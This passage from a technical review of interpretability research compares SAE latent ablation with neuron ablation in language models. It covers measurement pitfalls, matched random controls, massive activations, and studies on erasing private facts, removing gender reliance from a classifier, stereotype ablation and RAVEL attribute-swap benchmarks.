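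A small share of changed logits does not prove that an edit is specific. An edit that makes the model repeat one word on every topic could change very few logits and still ruin the output. The version of this measure without a threshold also does not account for the size of the change.

### Comparing methods at equal target effect

The ranking of two interventions can depend on how their side effects are measured. Suppose a researcher tries to remove some knowledge from a model, once by ablating neurons and once by ablating latents. At the initial settings, ablating neurons lowers accuracy by 10 points on questions about the target knowledge and by 1 point on unrelated questions. Ablating latents lowers accuracy by 40 points on the target questions and by 4 points on the unrelated ones. If only the side effect is compared, neurons look safer, because ablating them does a quarter of the damage.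 If the target effect is divided by the side effect, the methods tie at 10. If the side effect is subtracted from the target effect, latents look far better, with 36 points against 9 for neurons.

To settle the matter, the researcher varies how many units each method ablates and reads off the side effects at equal target effect. In this invented case, the results are:

| Drop on the target | Drop on unrelated questions, neurons | Drop on unrelated questions, latents |
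|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| 20 points | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| 40 points | 12 points | 4 points |

The ranking is now reversed, with latents doing less damage at every level. The ratio was misleading because the damage from neurons grows faster than their effect on the target. This is plausible, since a researcher would ablate the neurons most specific to the target first and then have to use less specific ones. In other cases the curves might cross, so comparing whole curves is more informative than comparing one matched point.

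*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) condenses such curves into a table of slopes. For each steered behaviour, it records how fast every other behaviour changes as the steering strength increases, up to the point where the text degrades. The table covers many side effects at once, but a single slope would not show the bend in the neuron column above. Curves also don't always rise steadily. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, some weak interventions improved off-target scores.

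Comparing edits of unequal strength can still be informative if the stronger edit also does less damage. Chen and colleagues erased about 80 percent of the private facts by editing latents and 65 percent by editing neurons. That difference in strength should have made the latent edit's side effects look worse.

### Equal size, in the same layer

Methods can also differ in how far they move the activation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures this relative to the activation's original length:

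$$\rho = \frac{\|x' - x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

In its experiments, the text was often unstable or degenerate when $\rho$ was large. Edits can be compared at the same $\rho$, to see how much each achieves for a given disturbance, or at the same target effect, to see how much damage each does. Both comparisons are useful, and they can give different results.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) gives an example in which correcting for the size of the perturbation reversed a conclusion. The paper compares how much Gemma-2-2B is affected by the rarest latents in a trained SAE and by latents in an untrained, random dictionary that fire equally often. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones by raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of perturbation length. Both differences were statistically significant, and both measurements used the same latents.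 Rare latents tend to fire weakly, so ablating one removes a shorter vector. The median length was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth.

The edits being compared should also act in the same layer. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) matched the total size of the edits, but an apparent advantage of latents on Gemma-2-9B reversed once the competing direction acted only in the SAE's layer.

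### Random units as a control

Any sufficiently large edit disturbs a model. To find out how much of an effect comes from the chosen unit, researchers repeat the edit with random units that resemble it. *Context-Grounding Gains* reports the KL divergence caused by a learned direction and by matched random directions at five strengths. At strength 20, the learned direction caused a divergence of 0.076 and the random ones 0.041. Across all five strengths, the random directions caused 54 to 60 percent as much divergence as the learned one. Without this comparison, the disturbance would look more specific to the learned direction than it is.

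For latents, firing rate and strength matter as well as length. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) matched both in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards topics unrelated to the user's question, for instance by boosting a latent for body positions while asking about probability. In 3.8 percent of 4,877 responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer.

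To find latents involved in this self-correction, the researchers compared answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong questions, and identified 26 latents that responded differently. Zeroing all 26 reduced successful self-correction to 2.8 percent. The researchers then repeated the experiment, using the same prompts and random seeds, with three random sets of 26 latents that fired about as often and as strongly. Zeroing these gave a rate of 4.2 percent, which was higher than the rate without ablation, but within the margin of error. Ablating active latents in general therefore does not explain the reduction.

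The fall from 3.8 to 2.8 percent is about 2.8 standard errors if the responses are independent, but they shared only 38 prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A test on 20 new prompts supports the result. The initial rate there was 5.0 percent, and ablation reduced it by 30 to 45 percent. To check for one possible side effect, the researchers also measured the quality of the model's first attempt, which barely changed (26.3 out of 100 before ablation and 27.4 after). The control does not establish what the 26 latents represent. About half fired more on correctly matched answers, and ablating either half reduced self-correction.

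A stricter control compares the intervention with another that has equally large side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested directions computed from contrasting examples against three controls: random directions of equal length, directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that changed predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. The directions computed with the correct labels shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero.

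### The token at which the researcher measures

A latent fires on many tokens, and ablating it can have a different effect at each. Researchers who want a single number often ablate the latent at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël points out that the token measured then depends on the SAE. Two SAEs may contain nearly the same latent, but if it peaks on a different token in each, the researcher ends up comparing its effects in two unrelated contexts.

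Noël trained six SAEs on each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model's six SAEs started from the same initial weights, so that a given latent would mean the same thing in each, and differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Any two of a model's SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9 percent of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 percent in Gemma-3-1B. Choosing at random among the tokens on which the latent fired would have given 3.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

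Noël then ablated the latents and recorded the KL divergence, first at each SAE's own top tokens and then at tokens shared by all six SAEs. With each SAE's own tokens, differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance in the results for Gemma-2-2B and 11.9 percent for Gemma-3-1B. At shared tokens, these shares fell to 0.0 and 2.4 percent, so most of the apparent differences came from the choice of token.

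The shared-token test only included latents that fired in all six SAEs at a common token, which excluded 45 percent of latents in one model and 65 percent in the other. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens left 6.3 percent in Gemma-3-1B, so the correction is less complete there. The SAEs were also small and briefly trained, but top tokens differ between full-scale SAEs too. Among six that Google released for Gemma-2-2B, no pair had the same top token for more than 48 percent of matched latents. Sampling more text does not help, because each latent then has more places to peak. In Noël's own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, agreement fell from 18.1 to 10.0 percent as the sample grew sixteenfold.

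The same problem should affect comparisons between neurons and latents, since a neuron and a latent will usually activate most strongly on different tokens. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the test tokens in advance and using them for both. Metrics that average over a fixed set of texts, with the ablation active throughout, already use the same tokens for both.

### Massive activations

Many transformers produce a few enormous activation values on certain tokens, often the first in the text. These massive activations attract attention from other tokens but carry little information about the content. They can make one direction in the residual stream account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers they examined.

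An SAE has to reconstruct the dominant direction, but it can do so in many ways. Suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and the activation is $(6, 0)$. Two latents with decoder vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each firing at 5, reconstruct the activation exactly because their second coordinates cancel. Zeroing the first latent leaves $(3, -4)$, which halves the dominant component and changes the second coordinate from 0 to $-4$. The model's predictions may get much worse, even though neither latent represents a concept that the model uses.

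Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models, using several random seeds for each. They ranked latents by how much zeroing each one raised the loss, and checked whether the top 50 had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in an SAE from another seed. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, the top latents were less reproducible than random ones. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

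In four models, removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the added loss, so broken cancellation caused most of the damage. The problem did not appear in SAEs trained with an $L_1$ penalty, or in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction held less of the variance and about 90 percent of the top latents recurred.

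One remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents that recurred, from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For an existing SAE, researchers can leave out latents whose decoder vectors have a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. This excluded at most 4 percent of latents and worked nearly as well. In GPT-2, ablating one of the top 50 latents then added an average of 0.013 to the loss instead of 0.097, raising perplexity by 1.3 percent instead of about 10 percent.

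Leaving the first token unedited, as Guo and colleagues do, is a simpler precaution, but it does not work in every model. Ignoring that token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 percent. In models like Qwen, researchers need to exclude the affected latents from both the candidates for ablation and the random control sets. Otherwise, ablating the controls could do unusually large damage and make the chosen latents look specific by comparison.

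## Comparisons in which latents did less damage than neurons

In three studies from 2024 and 2025, researchers edited the same model through its latents and through its neurons, and editing the latents had narrower effects each time. The size of the difference is hard to trust because none of the studies compared the two methods at equal effect on the target. Also, two of them used coordinates of the residual stream or of a block's output as neurons, and these lack the privileged basis of an MLP's hidden layer.

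### How far one ablation spreads across the vocabulary

Gao and colleagues applied their measure of ablation sparsity to GPT-2 small, using SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8. They zeroed the latents at a given token one at a time and recorded how every logit changed over 16 tokens at or after that position. They then combined all the changes into one list and computed the threshold-free version of the score. Latents scored 10 to 14 percent, while residual coordinates scored 60 percent.

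GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An ablation would score 10 to 14 percent if it changed about 5,000 to 7,000 logits per token by equal amounts and left the rest alone, and 60 percent if it did the same to about 30,000. Removing a latent therefore has a much narrower effect than removing a residual coordinate, but it still affects a good part of the vocabulary.

The score for residual coordinates is close to what pure noise would give. If the logit changes were random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute size would be $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the score would be

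$$\frac{(\text{mean of } |\Delta\ell|)^2}{\text{mean of } \Delta\ell^2} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

This is unsurprising for coordinates without a privileged basis. The result is good evidence that latents are more selective than arbitrary directions, but weaker evidence that they are more selective than neurons in the MLP's hidden layer, which might well score below 60 percent.

The score also combines spread across the vocabulary with spread across later tokens. A latent whose removal disrupted every logit on three of the 16 tokens and changed nothing on the other 13 would score about 12 percent, the same as a latent with a small, limited effect on all 16. Because the score does not measure the size of the changes, it cannot show which ablation does more harm.

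The advantage also depends on how many latents the SAE lets fire at once. Latents had sparser effects as this number increased, but the trend reversed at 512. This is probably because 512 is close to the stream's 768 dimensions, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to find sparse structure.

### Erasing private facts from Gemma-2

Chen and colleagues used neurons from the MLP's hidden layer and measured behaviour. They first tested ordinary ablation on known facts, such as the official language of a region, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Zeroing the most active latent in the residual stream after an MLP block reduced this probability by about 60 percent, roughly three times as much as zeroing one neuron. Zeroing every latent above a threshold reduced it by about 85 percent, compared with about 45 percent for neurons.

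Part of that difference may come from the SAE itself. The researchers dropped the error term but compared the result with the untouched model, so only the latent condition includes damage from imperfect reconstruction. These tests also measured only the target effect.

The erasure experiment measured side effects too. The researchers invented 1,500 private facts, 500 each of phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, and wrote six phrasings of every query. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on this material and then tried to erase it by changing the weights of the MLP blocks. The approximate results were:

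| Measure | Edit by neurons | Edit by latents |
|---|---|---|
| Private queries the model no longer answers | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| The same, with the query rephrased | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Unrelated queries still answered correctly (locality) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The latent edit did better on every row, so the result does not depend on how erasure is weighed against damage. The perplexity figures are presumably increases, in which case the average loss per token rose by about 0.26 after the neuron edit and 0.10 after the latent edit. Even the smaller increase is large for an edit that removed some contact details.

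After the neuron edit, the models still revealed about 75 percent of the private facts in response to rephrased queries, but they answered only 20 percent of unrelated queries correctly. They answered 70 percent of unrelated queries correctly after the latent edit, so low accuracy before the edit cannot explain the 20 percent. The neuron edit apparently harmed unrelated knowledge more than it harmed its target. This could mean that neurons are too polysemantic to edit selectively, that the method for finding the relevant neurons failed on these facts, or that fine-tuning had made the private facts unusually robust. Editing the same number of random neurons would have helped distinguish these explanations.

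### What the two weight edits change

Both edits change $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix through which an MLP block writes to the residual stream. The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the amount that neuron $c$ adds to residual coordinate $r$ per unit of activation.

In the neuron edit, Chen and colleagues used gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer, and selected those above a threshold. They then set the whole column of each selected neuron to zero, which amounts to zero ablation of that neuron on every text.

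Their edit by latents, FeatureEdit, takes more steps:

1. For a chosen latent $i$, write down a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.
2. Multiply this vector by the transpose of the SAE's encoder matrix. The result, $h$, has one entry per neuron and represents how the latent relates to each of them.
3. Mark every neuron $c$ for which $|h_c|$ exceeds 0.1.
4. In the column of each marked neuron, set a single weight to zero and leave the others.

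None of these steps uses the latent's activity on a particular text, so FeatureEdit lacks the protection that ordinary latent ablation provides where the latent is inactive. Zeroing the weight in row $r$ and column $c$ changes the block's output at coordinate $r$ by $-W_{rc}\,a_c$ on every text that activates neuron $c$, whether or not the latent is active, so FeatureEdit is a partial ablation of neurons that uses an SAE to choose the weights.

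In Gemma-2-2B the residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, so zeroing one neuron's column removes 2,304 weights. The researchers note that a single fact can activate 20 or more neurons, and zeroing all their columns would remove over 46,000 weights. If $h$ has length 1, fewer than 100 of its entries can exceed 0.1, because their squares add up to 1. A partial ablation of one latent then removes fewer than 100 weights, less than a twentieth of the number removed by ablating one neuron.

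Removing fewer weights should by itself reduce the damage. Suppose a neuron writes to two coordinates, and the private fact depends on the first while an unrelated fact depends on the second. Zeroing the neuron's whole column of weights destroys both facts, but zeroing only the first weight spares the unrelated one. A researcher could find that weight without an SAE, for example by computing gradients for individual weights. The gap in locality and perplexity could therefore come largely from the finer edit. Chen and colleagues partly credit the smaller damage to editing fewer places, though they see that as a benefit of the latents' specificity.

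FeatureEdit also removed more of the target, especially when the query was rephrased. Its finer edit does not easily explain this, because zeroing fewer weights should normally remove less, so its choice of weights seems to have been better. Separating the effect of the finer edit from that of the selection method would require two more conditions, one that zeroes single weights chosen through neurons and one that zeroes whole columns chosen through latents. A third control could zero equally many weights at random.

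The published formulas leave some doubt about which weights FeatureEdit changed. Step 4 uses the latent's number as the row number, although latents are numbered arbitrarily and their numbers don't correspond to residual coordinates. With 36,864 latents and 2,304 rows, only about 6 percent of latents have a number that fits, so the edit that the researchers ran must have differed from the formula. The last equation also omits the row. Read literally, it zeroes entire columns, but the researchers say their method changes specific positions. They also say they used latents from the residual stream after the MLP block, but $h$ has one entry per neuron, which would suit an SAE trained on the hidden layer.

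The researchers call their mapping from latents to weights suboptimal and expect a better one to need new algorithms. Their result is encouraging for SAEs as a guide to editing, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of ablating a latent in a running model.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) directly ablated latents to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender while preserving its ability to recognise professions. They fed short professional biographies to Pythia-70M, averaged the activations over all tokens, and trained a linear classifier on these averages to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could separate them perfectly by detecting gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors,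 female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), starts by estimating how much each latent in the model affects the classifier's output. This step picked out 67 latents. For each one, the researchers read the texts on which it fired and looked at the words most affected by removing it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, including one that fires on words about women in women's biographies, and zeroed them. An optional last step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those 55 latents still zeroed.

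They had planned to do the same with neurons, which they define as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, with or without a nonlinearity before it. They abandoned the plan because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons and so could not judge which to remove. Instead, they built a "neuron skyline", meant to show the best that neurons could do. It used the gender labels of the balanced test data to pick the 55 neurons with the largest effect on the classifier's reliance on gender. SHIFT had no access to those labels. The researchers gave neurons this advantage so that, if neurons still lost, poor human judgement in choosing them could not be the reason. They also gave latents the same advantage in a "feature skyline", which is the fairest comparison with the neurons.

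The first three columns of figures below come from their results. "Gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored as guesses about gender, so 50 percent is ideal. "Worst group" is its accuracy at predicting profession for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

| Condition | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Typical biographies | Atypical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
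| No ablation | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Call male professors and female nurses typical, since they match the training data, and the other two groups atypical. On a typical biography, a correct guess about profession is also a correct guess about gender. On an atypical one, it is always a wrong guess about gender. With groups of equal size, profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ therefore give

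$$\text{typical} = P + G - 50, \qquad \text{atypical} = P - G + 50.$$

Ablating latents with SHIFT almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, while ablating neurons removed less than half of it. A classifier that still uses gender has an advantage on typical biographies, so the smaller accuracy drop there from ablating neurons (0.6 points, compared with 6.8 for SHIFT) does not mean that neurons were safer. A classifier trained on balanced data scores 92.4 on these biographies, about the same as the original classifier scores after SHIFT. The better measure of SHIFT's side effect is the gap in overall profession accuracy between the ablated classifier and the one trained on balanced data. That gap was 4.5 points, and retraining closed it.

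The neuron edit was weaker, probably because it ablated the same number of units as the latent edit. Marks and colleagues also studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of that ability, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few latents destroyed the ability, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. If gender is similarly spread out, 55 neurons were too few to remove it. Ablating several hundred might have brought gender accuracy down to 54 percent, and the damage to profession accuracy at that point would have been more informative. The researchers also set neurons to their average values but latents to zero, which is a smaller mismatch.

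The researchers say the neuron edit failed because the neurons most involved in gender also help to identify professions. Superposition theory predicts this overlap, but the Pythia figures do not demonstrate it, because the edit never removed enough gender information for any damage to profession identification to show.

Results on Gemma-2-2B were more mixed. Ablating 43 latents lowered gender accuracy from 81.9 to 51.5 percent, but profession accuracy rose only to 76.0 percent, 19 points short of a classifier trained on balanced data. The ablation also did considerable damage on typical biographies, where profession accuracy fell from 99.6 to 77.5 percent. Retraining the classifier raised profession accuracy to 95.0 percent, so the ablated activations still contained information about professions, but not in a form the old classifier could use. Ablating 43 neurons made the results slightly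 worse: gender accuracy rose to 84.3 percent, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 18.2 to 5.6 percent. Ablating random latents changed almost nothing in either model, so the choice of latents mattered.

### Deleting the gendered words instead

The strongest objection to the SHIFT experiment is that it didn't need an SAE. Deleting pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then training a linear classifier on layer 1 of Pythia-70M, gives 93.7 percent accuracy on the balanced test data and 89.2 percent on the worst group. SHIFT with retraining got 93.1 and 89.0 percent. Word deletion gets only 86.5 percent overall at layer 4, where SHIFT's classifier read the activations, but that is still far above the biased classifier, and the classifier can be trained on a different layer.

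The latents also seem to have worked mainly by detecting words. Ten of the 55 belong to the SAE on the model's embeddings, where activations carry little beyond the identity of the current token. Ablating only these ten gives 85.6 percent accuracy overall and 72.3 percent on the worst group, close to the 88.5 and 76.0 percent from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gives 84 percent overall but 58.5 percent on the worst group.

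Samuel Marks, the first author, accepted the criticism, but he distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT did work as intended, though it could have failed, for example if the ablations had left enough gender information for the retrained classifier to pick up again. Marks agreed that word deletion matches it. He also considered that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever word deletion fails. He saw only very weak evidence against this and thought that tests on other tasks would have to settle it. He still saw one advantage in SHIFT, which is that it can reveal an unwanted correlation nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing about the correlation beforehand.

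The objection limits how far the result extends, though neurons still did worse than latents on the same task. A handful of words such as "she" and "his" carry most of the gender information in these biographies, and a latent that detects one word is about the easiest kind for an SAE to learn. Concepts that depend on context are harder to isolate, so ablating their latents may not have side effects as small as those seen in Pythia-70M.

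### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

Stereotypes are harder to remove, because the model should lose the association between a group and a job but still recognise the group. Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to do this in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. Their results show how much damage ablating latents can do when no list of words defines the target, but they can't be used to compare latents with neurons because the study did not ablate neurons.

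The researchers gave the model lists of eight names or eight professions and asked it to label each item. Labelling 400 names by race or gender tested recognition. Labelling 41 professions the same way tested stereotyping, since a profession has no race or gender. The model also assigned each profession a level of education. For race and gender, the researchers measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's labels and an even split. For education, they compared the labels with US employment statistics.

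They chose the top 100 latents in each layer in one of two ways. Attribution picks latents that contribute most to the probability of the model's answer, as estimated from gradients. Correlation picks latents whose activity best tracks the demographic label. They also tried the latents that both methods picked. Then they zeroed the chosen latents at the end of each item, just before the model produced the label. Some of the results were:

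| Task used to choose latents | Method | Change in profession bias | Name accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | −34.2% | 94.9 → 92.9 |
| Race of names | Correlation | +23.6% | 94.9 → 95.2 |
| Race of names | Picked by both | +96% | 94.9 → 95.1 |
| Race of professions | Correlation | +11.1% | 94.9 → 81.1 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | −6.1% | 87.3 → 88.0 |

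In the best case, ablation reduced race bias by a third and lowered accuracy in recognising names by two points, which makes it a fairly specific edit. But ablating the latents that both methods selected nearly doubled the bias, though one might expect those latents to represent race most purely. Name accuracy didn't fall, so a researcher who checked only that would have thought the edit harmless.

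Even in the best case, some of the damage does not show in the averages. Bias fell sharply for engineers, sheriffs and developers, but rose for janitors, sewers and carpenters. Measuring bias against an even split also has a weakness, because a model that answered at random would score as perfectly unbiased. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model becoming less sure of its answers. The small loss of name accuracy is evidence against a general breakdown, but it does not rule out a loss of confidence limited to professions.

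The clearest failure was in education, where attribution-based ablation increased the error in the labels by 75.5 percent. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for nearly everything. Its answers for teachers, which had covered several levels, concentrated on "Bachelor", and its answers for counsellors shifted there from "Master". Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse" and interpret it as the model falling back, without the ablated latents, on the label that was most frequent in training. The latents evidently carried information that the model needed to tell professions apart. Correlation-based ablation reduced the error by 30.7 percent. Attribution-based ablation was therefore the worst method for education, although it had worked best for race.

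Zeroing latents for one task also increased errors on another. Zeroing the attribution latents for gender stereotypes reduced gender bias in professions by 3.5 percent but increased the error in education labels by 34 percent. Zeroing the equivalent latents for race reduced race bias by 23 percent and increased the education error by 19 percent.

Ablation also degraded the model's text. The researchers used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of the edited model's output, mainly to detect broken formatting such as stray punctuation. Perplexity rose by 70.5 percent after the attribution-based ablation for gender stereotypes, compared with 3.4 percent after the ablation that reduced race bias by a third.

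The size of the edit may explain some of this. If the researchers edited all 42 layers, ablating 100 latents in each would remove 4,200, far more than the 55 that SHIFT removed. A few latents among them that are important for other tasks could account for much of the harm. The effects also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the item instead of after it, attribution-based ablation improved the perplexity of the output by about 11 percent on average but did little to reduce bias.

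## Comparisons in which latents did no better than neurons

None of the studies that favoured latents compared the methods at equal effect on the target. The RAVEL test avoids part of this problem because it scores an edit both on the fact it should change and on related facts it should leave alone. On this test, latents have mostly tied with neurons or lost to them. But the "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, and a later study suggests that neurons inside the MLP blocks are much better units.

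### Changing a city's country but not its continent

RAVEL tests, for example, whether an edit can make a model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. No real city is in both, so the edit can succeed only if the model stores the two facts separately and doesn't derive the continent from the country. The test uses the swap between prompts described earlier, called an interchange intervention. If the chosen units carry only the country, replacing their values at the token "Toronto" with their values from "Tokyo" should change the model's answer about the country to "Japan" without changing its answer about the continent.

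The researcher swaps a residual coordinate by copying a single number. To swap a latent, they encode both activations with the SAE, copy the latent's value from the Tokyo activation to the Toronto one, and decode the result.

The researcher also has to choose which units to swap, and can train a mask to do so. The mask has an adjustable number $m_i$ for each unit $i$, and sets the unit's value to a blend of its values for the two cities:

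$$v_i = (1-w_i)\,v_i^{\text{Toronto}} + w_i\,v_i^{\text{Tokyo}}, \qquad w_i=\sigma(m_i/T),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $m_i$ until the model gives the desired answers. Lowering $T$ during training pushes each $w_i$ towards 0 or 1, so the finished mask either swaps a unit or leaves it alone.

A mask can only choose among existing units, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps coordinates along the rotated axes. For example, in a layer with two neurons, the country might lie along (0.6, 0.8) and the continent along (−0.8, 0.6). If Tokyo's readout is higher than Toronto's by 1 on each, the two activations differ by (−0.2, 1.4). Swapping neuron 2 changes the country's readout by 1.12 and the continent's by 0.84. Swapping neuron 1 has little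 effect on either, and swapping both neurons changes both readouts by 1, so no mask over the neurons can separate the two facts. If DAS finds the rotation that makes (0.6, 0.8) an axis, swapping along that axis changes the country's readout by 1 and leaves the continent's unchanged.

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL from five kinds of entities, including 3,552 cities, and tested these methods on Llama2-7B. On entities that did not appear in the training data, latents scored 48.6 percent, a mask over residual coordinates 52.2, DAS 56.5, and swapping the entire activation 40.5. The comparison was somewhat unfair to latents because a linear classifier had selected them for the information they carried about each attribute, whereas the mask and DAS were trained directly on the results of edits.

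DAS also had side effects. When the researchers trained it only to change a city's continent, the subspace it found also changed the city's time zone 62 percent of the time. Training it to preserve the other attributes as well raised the overall score to 60.1 percent, but it still could not separate a city's country from its language.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made the comparison fairer by training a mask for every kind of unit. They kept 40 cities whose names are single tokens and whose country and continent GPT-2 small predicted correctly. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 swaps for each attribute, and they reserved a fifth of the swaps for testing.

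They tested four public SAEs trained on the residual stream. OpenAI's keeps only the strongest latents at each token, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. Apollo Research trained the other two "end to end", meaning they were also trained to preserve the model's predictions. One of these was trained to preserve activations in later layers as well. The table shows the results at layer 1 for edits meant to change the country. The last column gives the share of the model's knowledge about the cities that survived when the researchers spliced in the SAE without editing anything.

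| Units swapped | Country changes | Continent stays | Score | Knowledge kept without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

The mask for residual coordinates swapped 89 percent of them, which is close to replacing Toronto's whole vector with Tokyo's, so their score of 71 is not evidence of selectivity. The country changed almost every time, and the continent stayed the same in fewer than half of the cases. Many of the cases where it stayed the same were probably pairs of cities on the same continent, where the swap doesn't change the correct answer.

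The opposite edit, which should change the continent and keep the country, supports this reading. Its mask swapped only 12 percent of the coordinates. The country stayed the same in 97 percent of cases and the continent was right in 48 percent, for a score of 72. The edit that swapped nearly all the coordinates scored almost the same. If slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent, an edit that doesn't separate the two facts at all would score a little over 70.

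OpenAI's SAE shows the same pattern, with 95 and 51 percent on one edit and 97 and 49 percent on the other. Its 2-point lead over residual coordinates is within the margin of error for about 320 test pairs. The tie between latents and coordinates is therefore best read as a failure of both. DAS swapped 76 percent of its rotated coordinates and still preserved the continent in 93 percent of cases, so the large number of swapped units was not itself the problem.

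The other three SAEs did worse than this baseline, partly because splicing them in had already removed much of the model's knowledge. But the 1 percent for the last SAE fits poorly with the rest of its row, because swapping latents could hardly have produced the right country 86 percent of the time if the SAE's reconstruction had destroyed the model's knowledge of cities.

Poor reconstruction does not fully explain the SAEs' low scores. At layer 5, the model kept 83 to 84 percent of its knowledge with either Apollo SAE in place, but both SAEs scored only 44 on the country edit, compared with 70 for OpenAI's SAE and 73 for residual coordinates.

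DAS scored 94 at both layers, so GPT-2 small seems to store country and continent separately enough for an edit to change one without the other. The advantage of DAS is probably smaller than the gap in scores. A rotation of GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream has nearly 295,000 free parameters, compared with 768 for a mask, and the same 40 cities appeared in the training and test pairs. DAS could therefore have learned something about each city instead of a general direction for countries. Its much lower score on unseen entities in Llama2-7B is consistent with this, although the model and the attributes were different.

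### Larger models and better autoencoders

SAEs have improved since 2024. *SAEBench* ran the RAVEL test on SAEs of seven designs, using masks trained to change the target attribute and preserve the others. Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual sparsity levels. Scores also tended to rise with the number of latents active per token, even beyond 400, though researchers normally aim for 20 to 200. The suggested explanation is that a strict limit on active latents forces several concepts into each one, so swapping one latent changes more than one fact.

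As an upper reference point, the researchers trained DAS together with a mask, using five times as many passes over the training data as they used for the latent masks, and reached 0.87. They did not run the RAVEL test on neurons, so these results show which latents are better but not whether the best ones outperform neurons. In other parts of *SAEBench*, latents identified labelled concepts more accurately than single residual coordinates did, and a language model could describe latents better than it could describe MLP neurons. Both tests concern when a unit activates and involve no intervention.

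In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) directly compared residual coordinates with SAE latents by training masks over each. The latents came from two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Half of their RAVEL cases require the answer to change and half require it to stay the same. The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers in its best layer.

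| Units swapped | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Residual coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Entire vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

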